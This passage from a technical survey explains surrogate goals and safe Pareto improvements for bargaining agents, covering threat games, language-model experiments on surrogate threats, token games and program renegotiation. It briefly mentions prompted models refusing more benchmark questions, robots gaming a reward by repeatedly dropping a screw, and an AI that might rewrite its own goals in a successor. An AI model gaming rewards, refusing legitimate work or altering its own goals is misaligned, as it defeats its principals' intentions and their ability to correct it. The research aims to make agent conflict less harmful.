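These figures assume that the threatener always carries out a threat that the agent refuses, which Clifton acknowledges is a simplification. In a single encounter, a threatener gains nothing and loses 2 by carrying out the threat after the target has refused, so a target that knows this can ignore the threat. But the threatener may have committed itself in advance, may want to protect its reputation, or may be spiteful. In Baumann (2019), *Surrogate goals and private information*, the target doesn't know whether the threatener would benefit from carrying out the threat. It should give in if the probability that the threatener would benefit, multiplied by the harm, is greater than the loss from giving in. If the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out, it should give in when that probability is above one half.

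### Why the agent has to treat both threats alike

Once threats have moved to the surrogate goal, the target would like its agent to refuse all of them, which would reduce its loss from 2.5 to 0. But a threatener that expects this loses 1.9 by threatening the surrogate goal. If the agent still gives in to half of the threats against the true goal, the threatener gains 1.5 by making those instead, so it goes back to threatening the true goal.

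Even a small difference in refusal rates can change the threatener's preference. If the agent refuses real threats 50% of the time, the threatener prefers the surrogate goal only while the agent refuses surrogate threats less than about 50.7% of the time. The agent could keep the threatener's attention on surrogate threats by giving in to them more often, but refusing only 40% of them would raise the target's loss from 2.5 to 3 and the threatener's gain from 1.55 to 2.24.

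The designer doesn't need to know the probability of refusal, as long as it is the same for both kinds of threat. In every row of the table, the target loses less and the threatener gains slightly more. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, contrast surrogate goals with paying the threatener to leave the agent alone. A payment of 1.5 matches what the threatener expects to gain from a threat if the agent refuses half the time. If the agent refuses only 10% of the time, the threatener expects to gain 4.3 and will reject the offer. If it refuses 80% of the time, a threat would lose the threatener 0.6 on average, so the agent has no reason to pay. To set the right price, the designer would have to predict how the two sides would have bargained.

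A commitment never to give in also avoids that prediction, but it takes away everything the threatener hoped to gain. Baumann warns that threateners might punish such commitments to discourage them, and that they would target the true goal. They have no such reason to punish an agent for adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, likewise values the wider class of methods because they can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power.

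### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals, using agents built on language models. The surrogate goal was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. They compared four ways of giving a model this goal:

- Prompting: a single prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to treat $1,000 burned as it would treat $1,000 spent on harming the user, and gives labelled examples of different kinds of threat.
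- Three-step scaffolding: a program calls the model three times. In the first call, the model decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it in the second call as the ordinary threat that the same money would have paid for. In the third call, the model responds to the rewritten text.
- Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translation step: the procedure is the same, but the researchers first train the model to do the rewriting, using 71 pairs of surrogate and ordinary threats.
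- End-to-end fine-tuning: the researchers train the model to respond to surrogate threats directly, as it originally responded to ordinary ones.

The three calls are separate so that the model has no information about surrogate goals when it decides whether to give in. If it were told that the threat was only to burn money, it might refuse because the user wouldn't be harmed. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model has to respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

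The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

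The researchers instructed all the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, because the test would not have made sense with the models' original behaviour. Some models seemed never to give in, and an agent that ignores every threat already treats surrogate and ordinary threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The results describe how well each method preserved the instructed behaviour, not how sensible that behaviour was.

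For each scenario, the researchers compared the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before the change with the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios. Because they had only 20 responses to each threat, they also had to correct for chance. If a model gives in to the ordinary threat 12 times out of 20 and to the surrogate threat 8 times, the squared difference is 0.04, but random variation would account for about 0.025 of that, which leaves an estimate of 0.015. The corrected estimate can be negative when the two rates are very close. A true squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

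The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from November 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. All three were more than two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The main results were:

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
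| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | Best | 9 points |

Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translation step also did better than prompting. The right-hand column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was threatening to burn it. Some were deliberately confusing, such as those in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house with money inside.

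Oesterheld and colleagues checked for other side effects. Fine-tuning and scaffolding left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting changed them considerably. Scaffolded models did well at ignoring pointless threats, and fine-tuned models generally did too, but prompted models were inconsistent. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. Prompting did make GPT-4 refuse far more often on a set of questions about attitudes and goals, and it lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness.

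The researchers favour three-step scaffolding because it had the fewest side effects. When the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text and responds as usual. The comparison with fine-tuning is less clear than their ranking implies, because they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that its results for three-step scaffolding covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

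Fine-tuning worked better when GPT-3.5 learned from its own earlier responses than when it learned from GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's own responses were about ordinary threats and never mentioned burning money, so it learned to answer a surrogate threat with reasoning that seemed to be about a different threat. It still behaved as intended in the 32 scenarios held out of its training.

Prompting may work better with current models, which follow complicated instructions more reliably. But the experiments tested only how the target responds, not how a threatener chooses which goal to threaten. In the threat game, that choice can depend on very small differences. Suppose an agent refuses 50% of ordinary threats and 53% of threats against the surrogate goal. The threatener would still prefer to threaten the surrogate goal only if carrying out that threat lowered its own payoff by no more than about 1.6,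 instead of 1.9.

Oesterheld and colleagues made the two kinds of threat equally costly, so a threatener has no reason to prefer either. They suggest that an agent could also become less willing to give in to threats against its true goal. A threatener would then do better to threaten the surrogate goal, but this would change how the agent responds to a threatener that overlooks the surrogate goal.

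### Proving that the agent cares

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the agent has it. A threatener that thinks the goal is a trick will threaten the true goal instead. Baumann points out that this need not leave the principal worse off, because the agent still cares about the true goal and can respond as it would have before. However, an agent that already has the surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, since news of it could attract threats. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it.

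A threatener that judges an agent by its behaviour would see evidence for its true goal and none for its surrogate goal. Behaviour is usually good evidence of what an agent wants. As Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, an agent that often acts to avoid death shows that it cares about survival. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal, such as preventing platinum spheres, does nothing to pursue it until someone makes a threat, because doing so would waste its principal's resources. The agent could use some of those resources on the surrogate goal to be more convincing, but the principal would lose them.

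One reply is that software can offer better evidence than behaviour. A threatener might run a faithful simulation of the agent, or developers might build systems whose goals anyone can inspect. Developers could also include the surrogate goal from the start, so there would be no later change to prove. Clifton suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. An agent could use one to prove that it has the surrogate goal without revealing whether it would give in to a threat.

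These proposals are for future systems, and the experiments with language models did not test any of them. Three-step scaffolding might be easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model because its rules are in readable code and prompts. The principal would still have to prove that the agent runs this code and has no hidden instruction to refuse surrogate threats.

### Keeping the goal out of ordinary decisions

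An agent that cares about burning money might also waste resources preventing it when nobody has made a threat, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. Baumann suggests choosing something that almost never happens without a threat, such as the creation of the platinum sphere. Another option is to make the goal dormant, so that the agent objects to the sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat.

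An agent with a dormant goal has to recognise threats, which Baumann expects to be hard to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade. For example, a supplier that says it will sell to someone else unless Bob pays more may just have a better offer. Burning one's own money is unusually easy to recognise as a threat, because people rarely have another reason to do it. Even so, the fine-tuned models changed their behaviour by about 9 points in scenarios without threats.

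The surrogate goal should also be separate from the true goal. If someone who wants to stay alive adopted preventing murder as a surrogate goal, one death threat would target both goals. A threatener might also combine separate threats against the two goals to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate harm with no upper limit, such as one that grows with the size of the sphere. A threatener can then increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

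### Surrogates for surrogates

Another objection is that the argument for adopting a surrogate goal applies again once the agent has one. The agent now cares about platinum spheres, so it has a reason to guard against threats to make them. It could add a second surrogate goal or delete the first. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who independently considered a similar idea in 2017, concluded that it fails for this reason. In his version, an AI system regards a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it as the worst possible thing. The system could see that such paper is likely to appear only because its utility function includes it, so it would want to build a successor without that goal.

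Clifton adds that adopting surrogates repeatedly could put the agent at a large disadvantage, because each new one has to be more attractive to the threatener than the last. If each surrogate reduces the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat by 0.1, the twentieth brings that loss to zero. If the agent refuses half the time, the threatener's expected gain is then 2.5, up from 1.5, and the threatener can expect to gain from making a threat unless the agent always refuses.

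Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes, for example by caring about keeping its new utility function. It isn't clear how to do this well, since the agent may later discover other good reasons to change. An agent that uses updateless decision theory might avoid the problem. It chooses the policy that best serves its original goal and follows it, instead of choosing the best action afresh each time. If the best policy is to take threats about spheres seriously, the agent will do so without changing its utility function, so it has no new goal to protect.

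### Better terms for the threatener

To draw threats away from the true goal, the surrogate has to be at least slightly better for the threatener to threaten, so adding it may lead to threats that would not otherwise have been made. In Clifton's game, threatening the true goal is profitable if the agent refuses less than 71.4% of the time, while threatening the surrogate is profitable up to 72.5%. At a refusal rate of 72%, a threatener that can threaten only the true goal makes no threat, and the target loses nothing. If the surrogate is available, the threatener expects to gain 0.03 by threatening it, so it does, and the target loses 1.4 on average.

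The range of refusal rates where this happens is narrow because the two threats cost almost the same. In practice their costs could differ much more, because death threats are illegal, threats to make platinum spheres generally are not, and advances in mining could make a sphere cheaper. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate whose vulnerability varies with circumstances in the same way as the true goal's. The experiments with language models used a simple version of this, in which the threatener burns the same sum it would otherwise have spent on doing harm.

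A designer may not know which threat is cheaper for a particular threatener. Baumann's model of private information calls the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat θ_O for the original goal and θ_S for the surrogate. The threatener aims at the surrogate if θ_S is higher. If T is the harm to the principal and p is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat, the benefit of having a surrogate is

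p · T · P(θ_S > θ_O)

The surrogate also improves the threatener's position in bargaining, because carrying out the threat has become cheaper. Under the Nash rule from the first section, which maximises the product of the gains, the principal has to concede half of this improvement. Its expected loss is

(α/2) · E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)]

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. Suppose θ_O and θ_S are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of θ_S is higher by μ. If α is 1, the results are:

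| μ | Probability that the surrogate is the target | Bargaining loss | Net benefit if p · T = 1 | Net benefit if p · T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.03 | −0.10 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.50 | −0.52 | 8.33 |

A generous surrogate concedes a lot to make sure that threats miss the true goal, which is worthwhile when the expected harm is large but not when it is small. The formula leaves out any extra threats that better terms might attract, so it is somewhat too favourable to generous surrogates.

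The threatener's uncertainty can also make a larger concession necessary. In Baumann (2019), *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, the threatener estimates how vulnerable the target is through each goal. Suppose it knows this exactly for the true goal but only roughly for the surrogate, and its main worry is making a threat that the target doesn't care about. In one example, the surrogate attracts the threat only if its average estimated vulnerability is more than 2.7 times that of the true goal. (This assumes a lognormal estimate whose logarithm has a variance of 1, and a threatener with utility 1 − 1/x at vulnerability x.) A threatener that likes risk could instead prefer the surrogate because of the uncertainty. Baumann does not know whether real situations involve trade-offs as strong as in this example.

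### When several agents have surrogate goals

A threat may put pressure on more than one agent. If someone threatens a woman's life, her relatives may also be willing to pay. Suppose she and three relatives would each pay 2, so a successful death threat brings in 8. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against her surrogate goal puts pressure only on her and brings in 2, so the threatener may prefer the death threat.

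Sharing one surrogate goal would solve this problem for the family, but not for agents whose goals overlap only partly. Two companies that use the same port might both adopt the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. Someone who would have threatened one company's warehouse could then threaten to burn money instead, and extract concessions from both. Baumann suggests that agents map their true goals to surrogates in a way that preserves the distances between goals, so that two agents' surrogates are as similar as their true goals.

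The agents would need to agree on this mapping even if their designers have never met. Some may gain by departing from it. For example, an agent with a rare surrogate might receive fewer threats, and a group of powerful agents might choose a common one and work together to prohibit threats against it. Baumann offers no solution to this problem.

### What the designer has to match

The designer can use this approach without writing down the target's whole payoff function. They still have to find a harmless event to stand in for each harm others might threaten, and make the agent respond to threats of either in the same way. In the experiments with language models, nobody had to decide how bad a damaged reputation was for the restaurant owner. The researchers matched surrogate threats to ordinary threats that would be equally bad for the threatener to carry out, and the model's response to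 the ordinary threat determined its response to the surrogate.

The matching is harder when the two situations differ in more than the harm. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a threat that would also involve a third party, whom burning money would not affect. The target may also have more options than giving in or refusing. A business facing negative advertisements could run positive ones, but the equivalent response to burning money is not obvious. Researchers could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat instead of specifying an equivalent for every response.

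Copying the agent's existing responses also copies its mistakes, though some of these become less harmful. Suppose an agent underestimates a harm and refuses 70% of threats when refusing 50% would reflect its principal's payoffs. In the threat game, this mistake raises the target's expected loss from 7.5 to 8.5 if the threats are against the true goal. With a surrogate, the extra refusals are harmless and the expected loss falls from 2.5 to 1.5. But if the agent overestimates the harm and refuses only 30% of threats, the expected loss with a surrogate is 3.5 instead of 2.5, because the agent more often gives away resources to prevent something that would not have hurt its principal.

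## Safe Pareto improvements: changing the game without predicting how it is played

Two parties can agree that a conflict would be wasteful and still fail to agree on how to avoid it. Suppose they play Chicken with these payoffs:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

They could sign a contract to both swerve, which would give each of them 3. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 without a contract, and no contract can give them both 5 because the payoffs never add up to more than 6. A party that expects less also has a reason to claim that it expects 5, since it may get better terms that way.

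A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however the original would have been played. The parties can accept such a change without agreeing on how the original game would have been played. Surrogate goals are one example.

### Making a clash harmless

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), introduce the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A 2021 draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer gives these payoffs:

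| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade a country without one, so each country is better off raising an army whatever the other does. Both therefore arm, and they go to war if both representatives demand the desert. If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that if both representatives demanded the desert, the result would be a harmless dispute worth 1 to each country instead of a war worth −3.

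An agreement only to disarm would not be safe, though. Without armies, demanding is better than refraining whatever the other country does, so both would demand and get 1 each. A country that would otherwise have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2. So the countries also tell their representatives to treat a clash without armies as if it were worth −3, the same as a war.

The representatives now face the same choice between demanding and refraining as they did with armies, and should make it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now have a dispute without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got with armies. If, for example, each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries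 don't need to know this probability to see that the change can't make them worse off.

Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5. For example, each country can instruct its representative to play the modified game if the other country has given the same instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in an equilibrium where they give conditional instructions like this. The proof assumes that the default already gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff.

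In some games, one side can make the change alone. Suppose two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always gets more by stealing some of the resource, so robot 2 restricts access, which slows both robots down. Robot 1's owner can forbid it to steal and give it new utilities for the combinations of projects, copied from the game with stealing. Robot 2 keeps its utilities but no longer has a reason to restrict access. Without the new utilities, robot 2's owner might worry that the ban on stealing would make the robots more likely to choose the project robot 1's owner prefers.

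Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that even an owner who can commit alone may have a reason not to commit to its favourite project. The other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, just as people often turn down unfair offers even when this costs them money.

### The two assumptions

These arguments make two assumptions about how the representatives play. The first is that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing one from the game doesn't change how they play. An action is strictly dominated if some other action does better whatever the other players do.

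The second assumption is that representatives play isomorphic games the same way once all dominated actions have been removed. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by relabelling the actions and applying a positive affine transformation to each player's payoffs, as in the first section. Neither assumption determines which equilibrium the representatives will choose, or whether they will reach one at all.

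The first assumption becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or meet repeatedly. For example, cooperation is a dominated action in a single Prisoner's Dilemma but can be sensible in a repeated one. The assumption also can't be extended to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative but sometimes equally good. Removing these in different orders can leave different outcomes, so the extended assumption would be inconsistent.

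The second assumption can fail because people often coordinate on an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to payoffs, such as its name. A representative might demand the desert more readily when no army is involved, whatever value it has been instructed to place on a clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that matters as part of the game. Two games with different contexts would then count as isomorphic only if their contexts also corresponded. This protects the assumption but makes it apply to fewer games.

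The two assumptions are at least consistent with each other. Representatives would satisfy both if they removed all dominated actions and then looked up what to do in a book with one page for each possible game structure. This would be true even if each had a different book and they often clashed as a result.

### Token games

A country that gives its representative a new utility has to convince the other country that it has done so. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) write in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this seems to require a lot of insight into how the representative makes decisions, and may be impossible if the decision-makers are the people with a stake in the outcome. They therefore look for commitments that an observer can check afterwards from what the players did.

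One method uses a token game, in which each player writes an action on a piece of paper and all players reveal their papers at once. The papers have no effect by themselves, but the players have committed in advance to what they will do in the real game for each combination of written actions. The players keep their own utilities, so the token game has to offer them payoffs that are better than those of the real game but have the same structure.

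Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken called Chicken with Concede. The payoffs are those given at the start of this section, but player 2 can also concede. If it does, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so we can assume that by default it never concedes. But conceding gives the two players a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome gives them more than 6.

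The players use this extra value to build a token game in which every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
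| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

In the second row, for example, player 1 dares and player 2 concedes, which gives them 8 and 0. Player 1 then pays 3 to player 2, leaving them with 5 and 3. Every new pair of payoffs is at least as good for both players as the original pair. A player who is sure the other will swerve can still expect 5, so the two don't have to agree about who would have backed down.

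Two Dare tokens still lead to a crash 5 times in 12 because the threat of a crash has to deter the players as much as it did before. If the players replaced the crash with a payoff of 4 each, Dare would become the better token whatever the other player chose. Both would choose it and get 4, and a player who would otherwise have got 5 would lose 1.

Some games allow token games without payments. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 example, two countries dispute a sea passage. Each would do better to claim only the disputed part than to claim the whole passage. But if both claimed the whole, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1, a total of 7. The outcomes they might reach by default total at most 5. By randomising over which country uses its navy, they can divide the 7 as they like. This allows a token game in which every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2.

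Finding a suitable token game is also easier than finding suitable new utilities. The first problem can be solved efficiently with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The second is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Burning money, paying each other and selling bets

The 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld also lets players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, and trade with an outsider.

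Burning money can help because an available outcome may give a player more than the rescaled game allows. In one example, each of player 1's payoffs v has to become 0.5v + 3, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. An outcome worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2 must therefore become worth 5 and 0. The players can get 5 each by choosing two actions that they would never choose by default, and player 2 then burns its 5. Player 2's payoffs have to stay the same because it gets 2 in an outcome that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. Its other payoffs include some above 2 and some below, and any change of scale that kept the 2 fixed would lower some of them. In two-player games without an ordinary token-game improvement, burning money can benefit at most one player.

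Payments make safe improvements much more common. If no outcome that might occur by default has the highest total payoff in the game, the players can always find a safe improvement. If some of these outcomes have the highest total, the players can find a safe improvement only if at least one player gets the same payoff in all of those highest-total outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest by default, and the player has some other possible payoff.

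For example, suppose player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 in ordinary Chicken when it dares and player 2 swerves. This outcome alone has the highest total payoff, 7, and it also gives player 1 its highest payoff. The players can therefore use a token game that changes each of player 1's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2 and leaves player 2's unchanged. Player 1 now gets 2 instead of 1 when it swerves and player 2 dares, and −6 instead of −9 when both dare.

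In the symmetric version at the start of this section, payments alone aren't enough, because every outcome except the crash has a total of 6. The players can instead commit to swerve in the real game, whatever tokens they choose, and to use payments to recreate the original payoffs. If both choose the Dare token, they together owe 24 to the holder of a security, and each ends up with −9 although nobody has crashed. They sell this security before choosing their tokens and share the proceeds. A buyer who expects each player to choose Dare with probability 1/6 would pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, so each player could gain 1/3 whatever happens.

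This is insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum and pay out after a bad result. Only the buyer needs to estimate how likely the players are to clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer have no way to influence them, and that the players not learn the price until they have chosen, so that the sale does not affect play. If nobody is willing to estimate probabilities, two groups of players in unrelated games could swap their securities.

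To find out how often these methods work, they generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn independently between 0 and 1.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| New utilities for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
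| New utilities, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token games with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments are far ahead in the first column, but in most of these games only one player gains. The other player has no reason to object, but also no reason to bother making commitments. If we count only games where both can gain, token games with payments are barely ahead of new utilities with payments.

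Players also have to agree on which improvement to use. With new utilities and no payments, both players had the same favourite in 97% of the games where an improvement existed. With token games and payments, they did in only 37% of the games where both could gain. All these figures are for games with random payoffs that no agents played, so they may have little bearing on disputes between real agents.

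### Programs that renegotiate

The players in these examples don't need beliefs about how the game would go. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) consider players who do have such beliefs and choose whatever they expect to be best. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting between their principals. If both assistants choose slot 1, principal 1 gets 3 and principal 2 gets 1. If both choose slot 2, these payoffs are reversed. If both choose slot 3, each principal gets 1. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and each principal gets 0.

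If each principal expects the other's assistant to give way, assistant 1 insists on slot 1, assistant 2 insists on slot 2, and no meeting takes place. To avoid this, each principal can add a renegotiation step to its program:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, use the default program.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Look up a replacement for that result, which must be at least as good for both players.
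4. If both programs name the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, keep to the default result.

For example, both programs might replace any clash between slots with slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a willingness to renegotiate doesn't weaken a principal's bargaining position. They compare a program with the same program plus renegotiation. The principal gets the default result if the two sides don't agree on a replacement, and at least as much if they do. This assumes that the other side won't punish a program just for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues think such punishment is implausible, since the willingness changes nothing unless the other side also agrees.

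But the principals still have to choose the same replacement. If one program proposes slot 1 and the other slot 2, renegotiation fails for the same reason as the original game. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable results, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient result from the overlap. The players have to use the same rule, but none has a reason to prefer one rule over another.

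With such programs, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each player can secure at least 1. Suppose program 1 accepts only slot 1, and would otherwise get 0. It can also offer results that give player 2 exactly 1, but only to programs it would otherwise fail to agree with. Player 2 gets 1 from slot 1 anyway, so the offer gives it no reason to refuse slot 1. Offering slot 2 as well would be riskier, because player 2 might then hold out for it. The proof assumes that the players are certain nobody will punish these added offers. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that some beliefs would keep the players from getting more than this guaranteed minimum.

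The comparison takes the default programs as given, but renegotiation may affect which defaults the principals choose. If two assistants that insist on different slots end up with slot 3, each principal gets a payoff of 1, the same as from giving way to an insistent opponent. A principal whose assistant would have given way may therefore tell it to insist, which changes the payoffs from 3 and 1 to 1 and 1. The modified desert game avoids this because the representatives still regard a clash as being as bad as a war.

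### How much the players need to know about payoffs

All these methods require some knowledge of payoffs, but not always numbers. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) helps show where numbers are necessary. It represents beliefs about play as links between the outcomes of different games, such as "if the agents clash in game A, they also clash in game B". Game B is a safe improvement on game A if its outcome is at least as good in every case the links allow. Checking this can be very hard if the links can take any form. But for links that follow from the paper's main assumptions about play, a computer can efficiently find every safe improvement by combining simple links into longer ones.

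In this framework, a principal has to judge whether one outcome is at least as good as another, but not by how much. The principal's ranking must be consistent, but it can leave some outcomes uncompared. Removing strictly dominated actions also requires only a ranking. Numbers become necessary when we assume that agents play isomorphic games alike, because we can't determine from a ranking alone whether two games are isomorphic. For example, if a crash in ordinary Chicken were worth −2 instead of −9, the players would rank the outcomes in the same order, but the probability of daring in the mixed equilibrium would rise from 1/6 to 2/5.

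Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest links that don't require games to be isomorphic. Suppose two players can both choose High or both choose Low, and prefer both choosing High. If we change the payoffs so that High becomes no worse and Low no better for either player, a player who chose High before should still choose it. We can check that the payoffs meet this condition without measuring how much they changed. But the link is weaker, because a player who chose Low before might now choose either. In their example, two players who would have got 7 each by both choosing Low could end up with 1 and 3 if only one of them switched.

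The constructions in this section therefore need different amounts of information:

| Construction | What the players must be able to do | What they must know about payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| New utilities for all agents | Prove what each agent's utility is | How each principal ranks the outcomes |
| New utilities for one agent | Prove what that agent's utility is | The same rankings, plus numbers for agents that keep their utilities |
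| Token games | Commit to actions for each combination of tokens | Numbers for every player |
| Token games with payments | Also commit to payments | Numbers on a common scale |
| Replacing a revealed default | Prove what they would have done | Which outcomes are improvements |
| Renegotiation | Read each other's programs | Which outcomes are improvements |

The representatives in the desert game receive numbers, so the first row may look surprising. But their principals wouldn't have to write those numbers down if they could tell an agent to treat a dispute without armies exactly as it would treat a war. The language-model experiments with surrogate goals used a similar shortcut. The principals must still be able to tell which actions are dominated and whether each new outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces.

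Token games have no such shortcut, because the players act on their own payoffs. Suppose the players in Chicken with Concede estimate the payoff of a crash as −9 when it is really −21. Two Dare tokens are then worth −7 instead of the −8 that the formula requires. In the token game's mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/11, compared with 1/12 in the original game. The token game is still better in every cell, but it is no longer isomorphic to the original, so we can't assume the players will play it the same way.

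Mistakes about the common scale can do more damage. If each unit player 1 transfers is worth only half a unit to player 2, player 2 gets 2.5 instead of 5 when it dares and player 1 swerves, and the change is no longer a Pareto improvement.

The fifth row describes another method from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper. Players credibly reveal what they would have done by default and commit to replacing bad outcomes with better ones. In Chicken, they could agree to both swerve whenever they would both have dared. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a safe improvement of this kind exists whenever an inefficient outcome survives the removal of dominated actions. But a player might falsely claim that it would have dared, so the method requires proof of what each player would have done without the agreement. Software whose code others can inspect might be able to provide this proof, but people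 usually can't.

Renegotiation also doesn't require a complete payoff table, because the programs only have to compare the result they are about to reach with a proposed replacement. Securing the guaranteed minimum takes more information, because each program has to know which outcomes are efficient, which depends on both sides' rankings.

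## Language-model agents whose utilities nobody wrote

The methods in the previous section assume that principals can at least rank the outcomes their agents could produce. Most agents people now deploy are language models, which get their objectives in words. Someone selling a car might tell an agent to get a good price without being pushy. The seller doesn't say how much money a friendlier conversation is worth, so the agent has to decide this from the instruction and whatever dispositions it acquired in training. Developers use numerical rewards in that training, but nobody writes a payoff function for the sale.

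Those dispositions differ widely between models. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each based on a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. In scenarios structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the option that was best for both sides together 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time.

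### Instructions instead of rewards

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that objectives stated in language will replace hand-written numerical rewards when several agents must coordinate. Their example is a team of warehouse robots that assembles furniture. An engineer has to choose a reward for picking up a screw, a penalty for collisions, and a way to divide the credit when two robots lift a tabletop together. Even after weeks of tuning, the robots may learn to earn reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw. It would be easier to tell them to work together efficiently without colliding.

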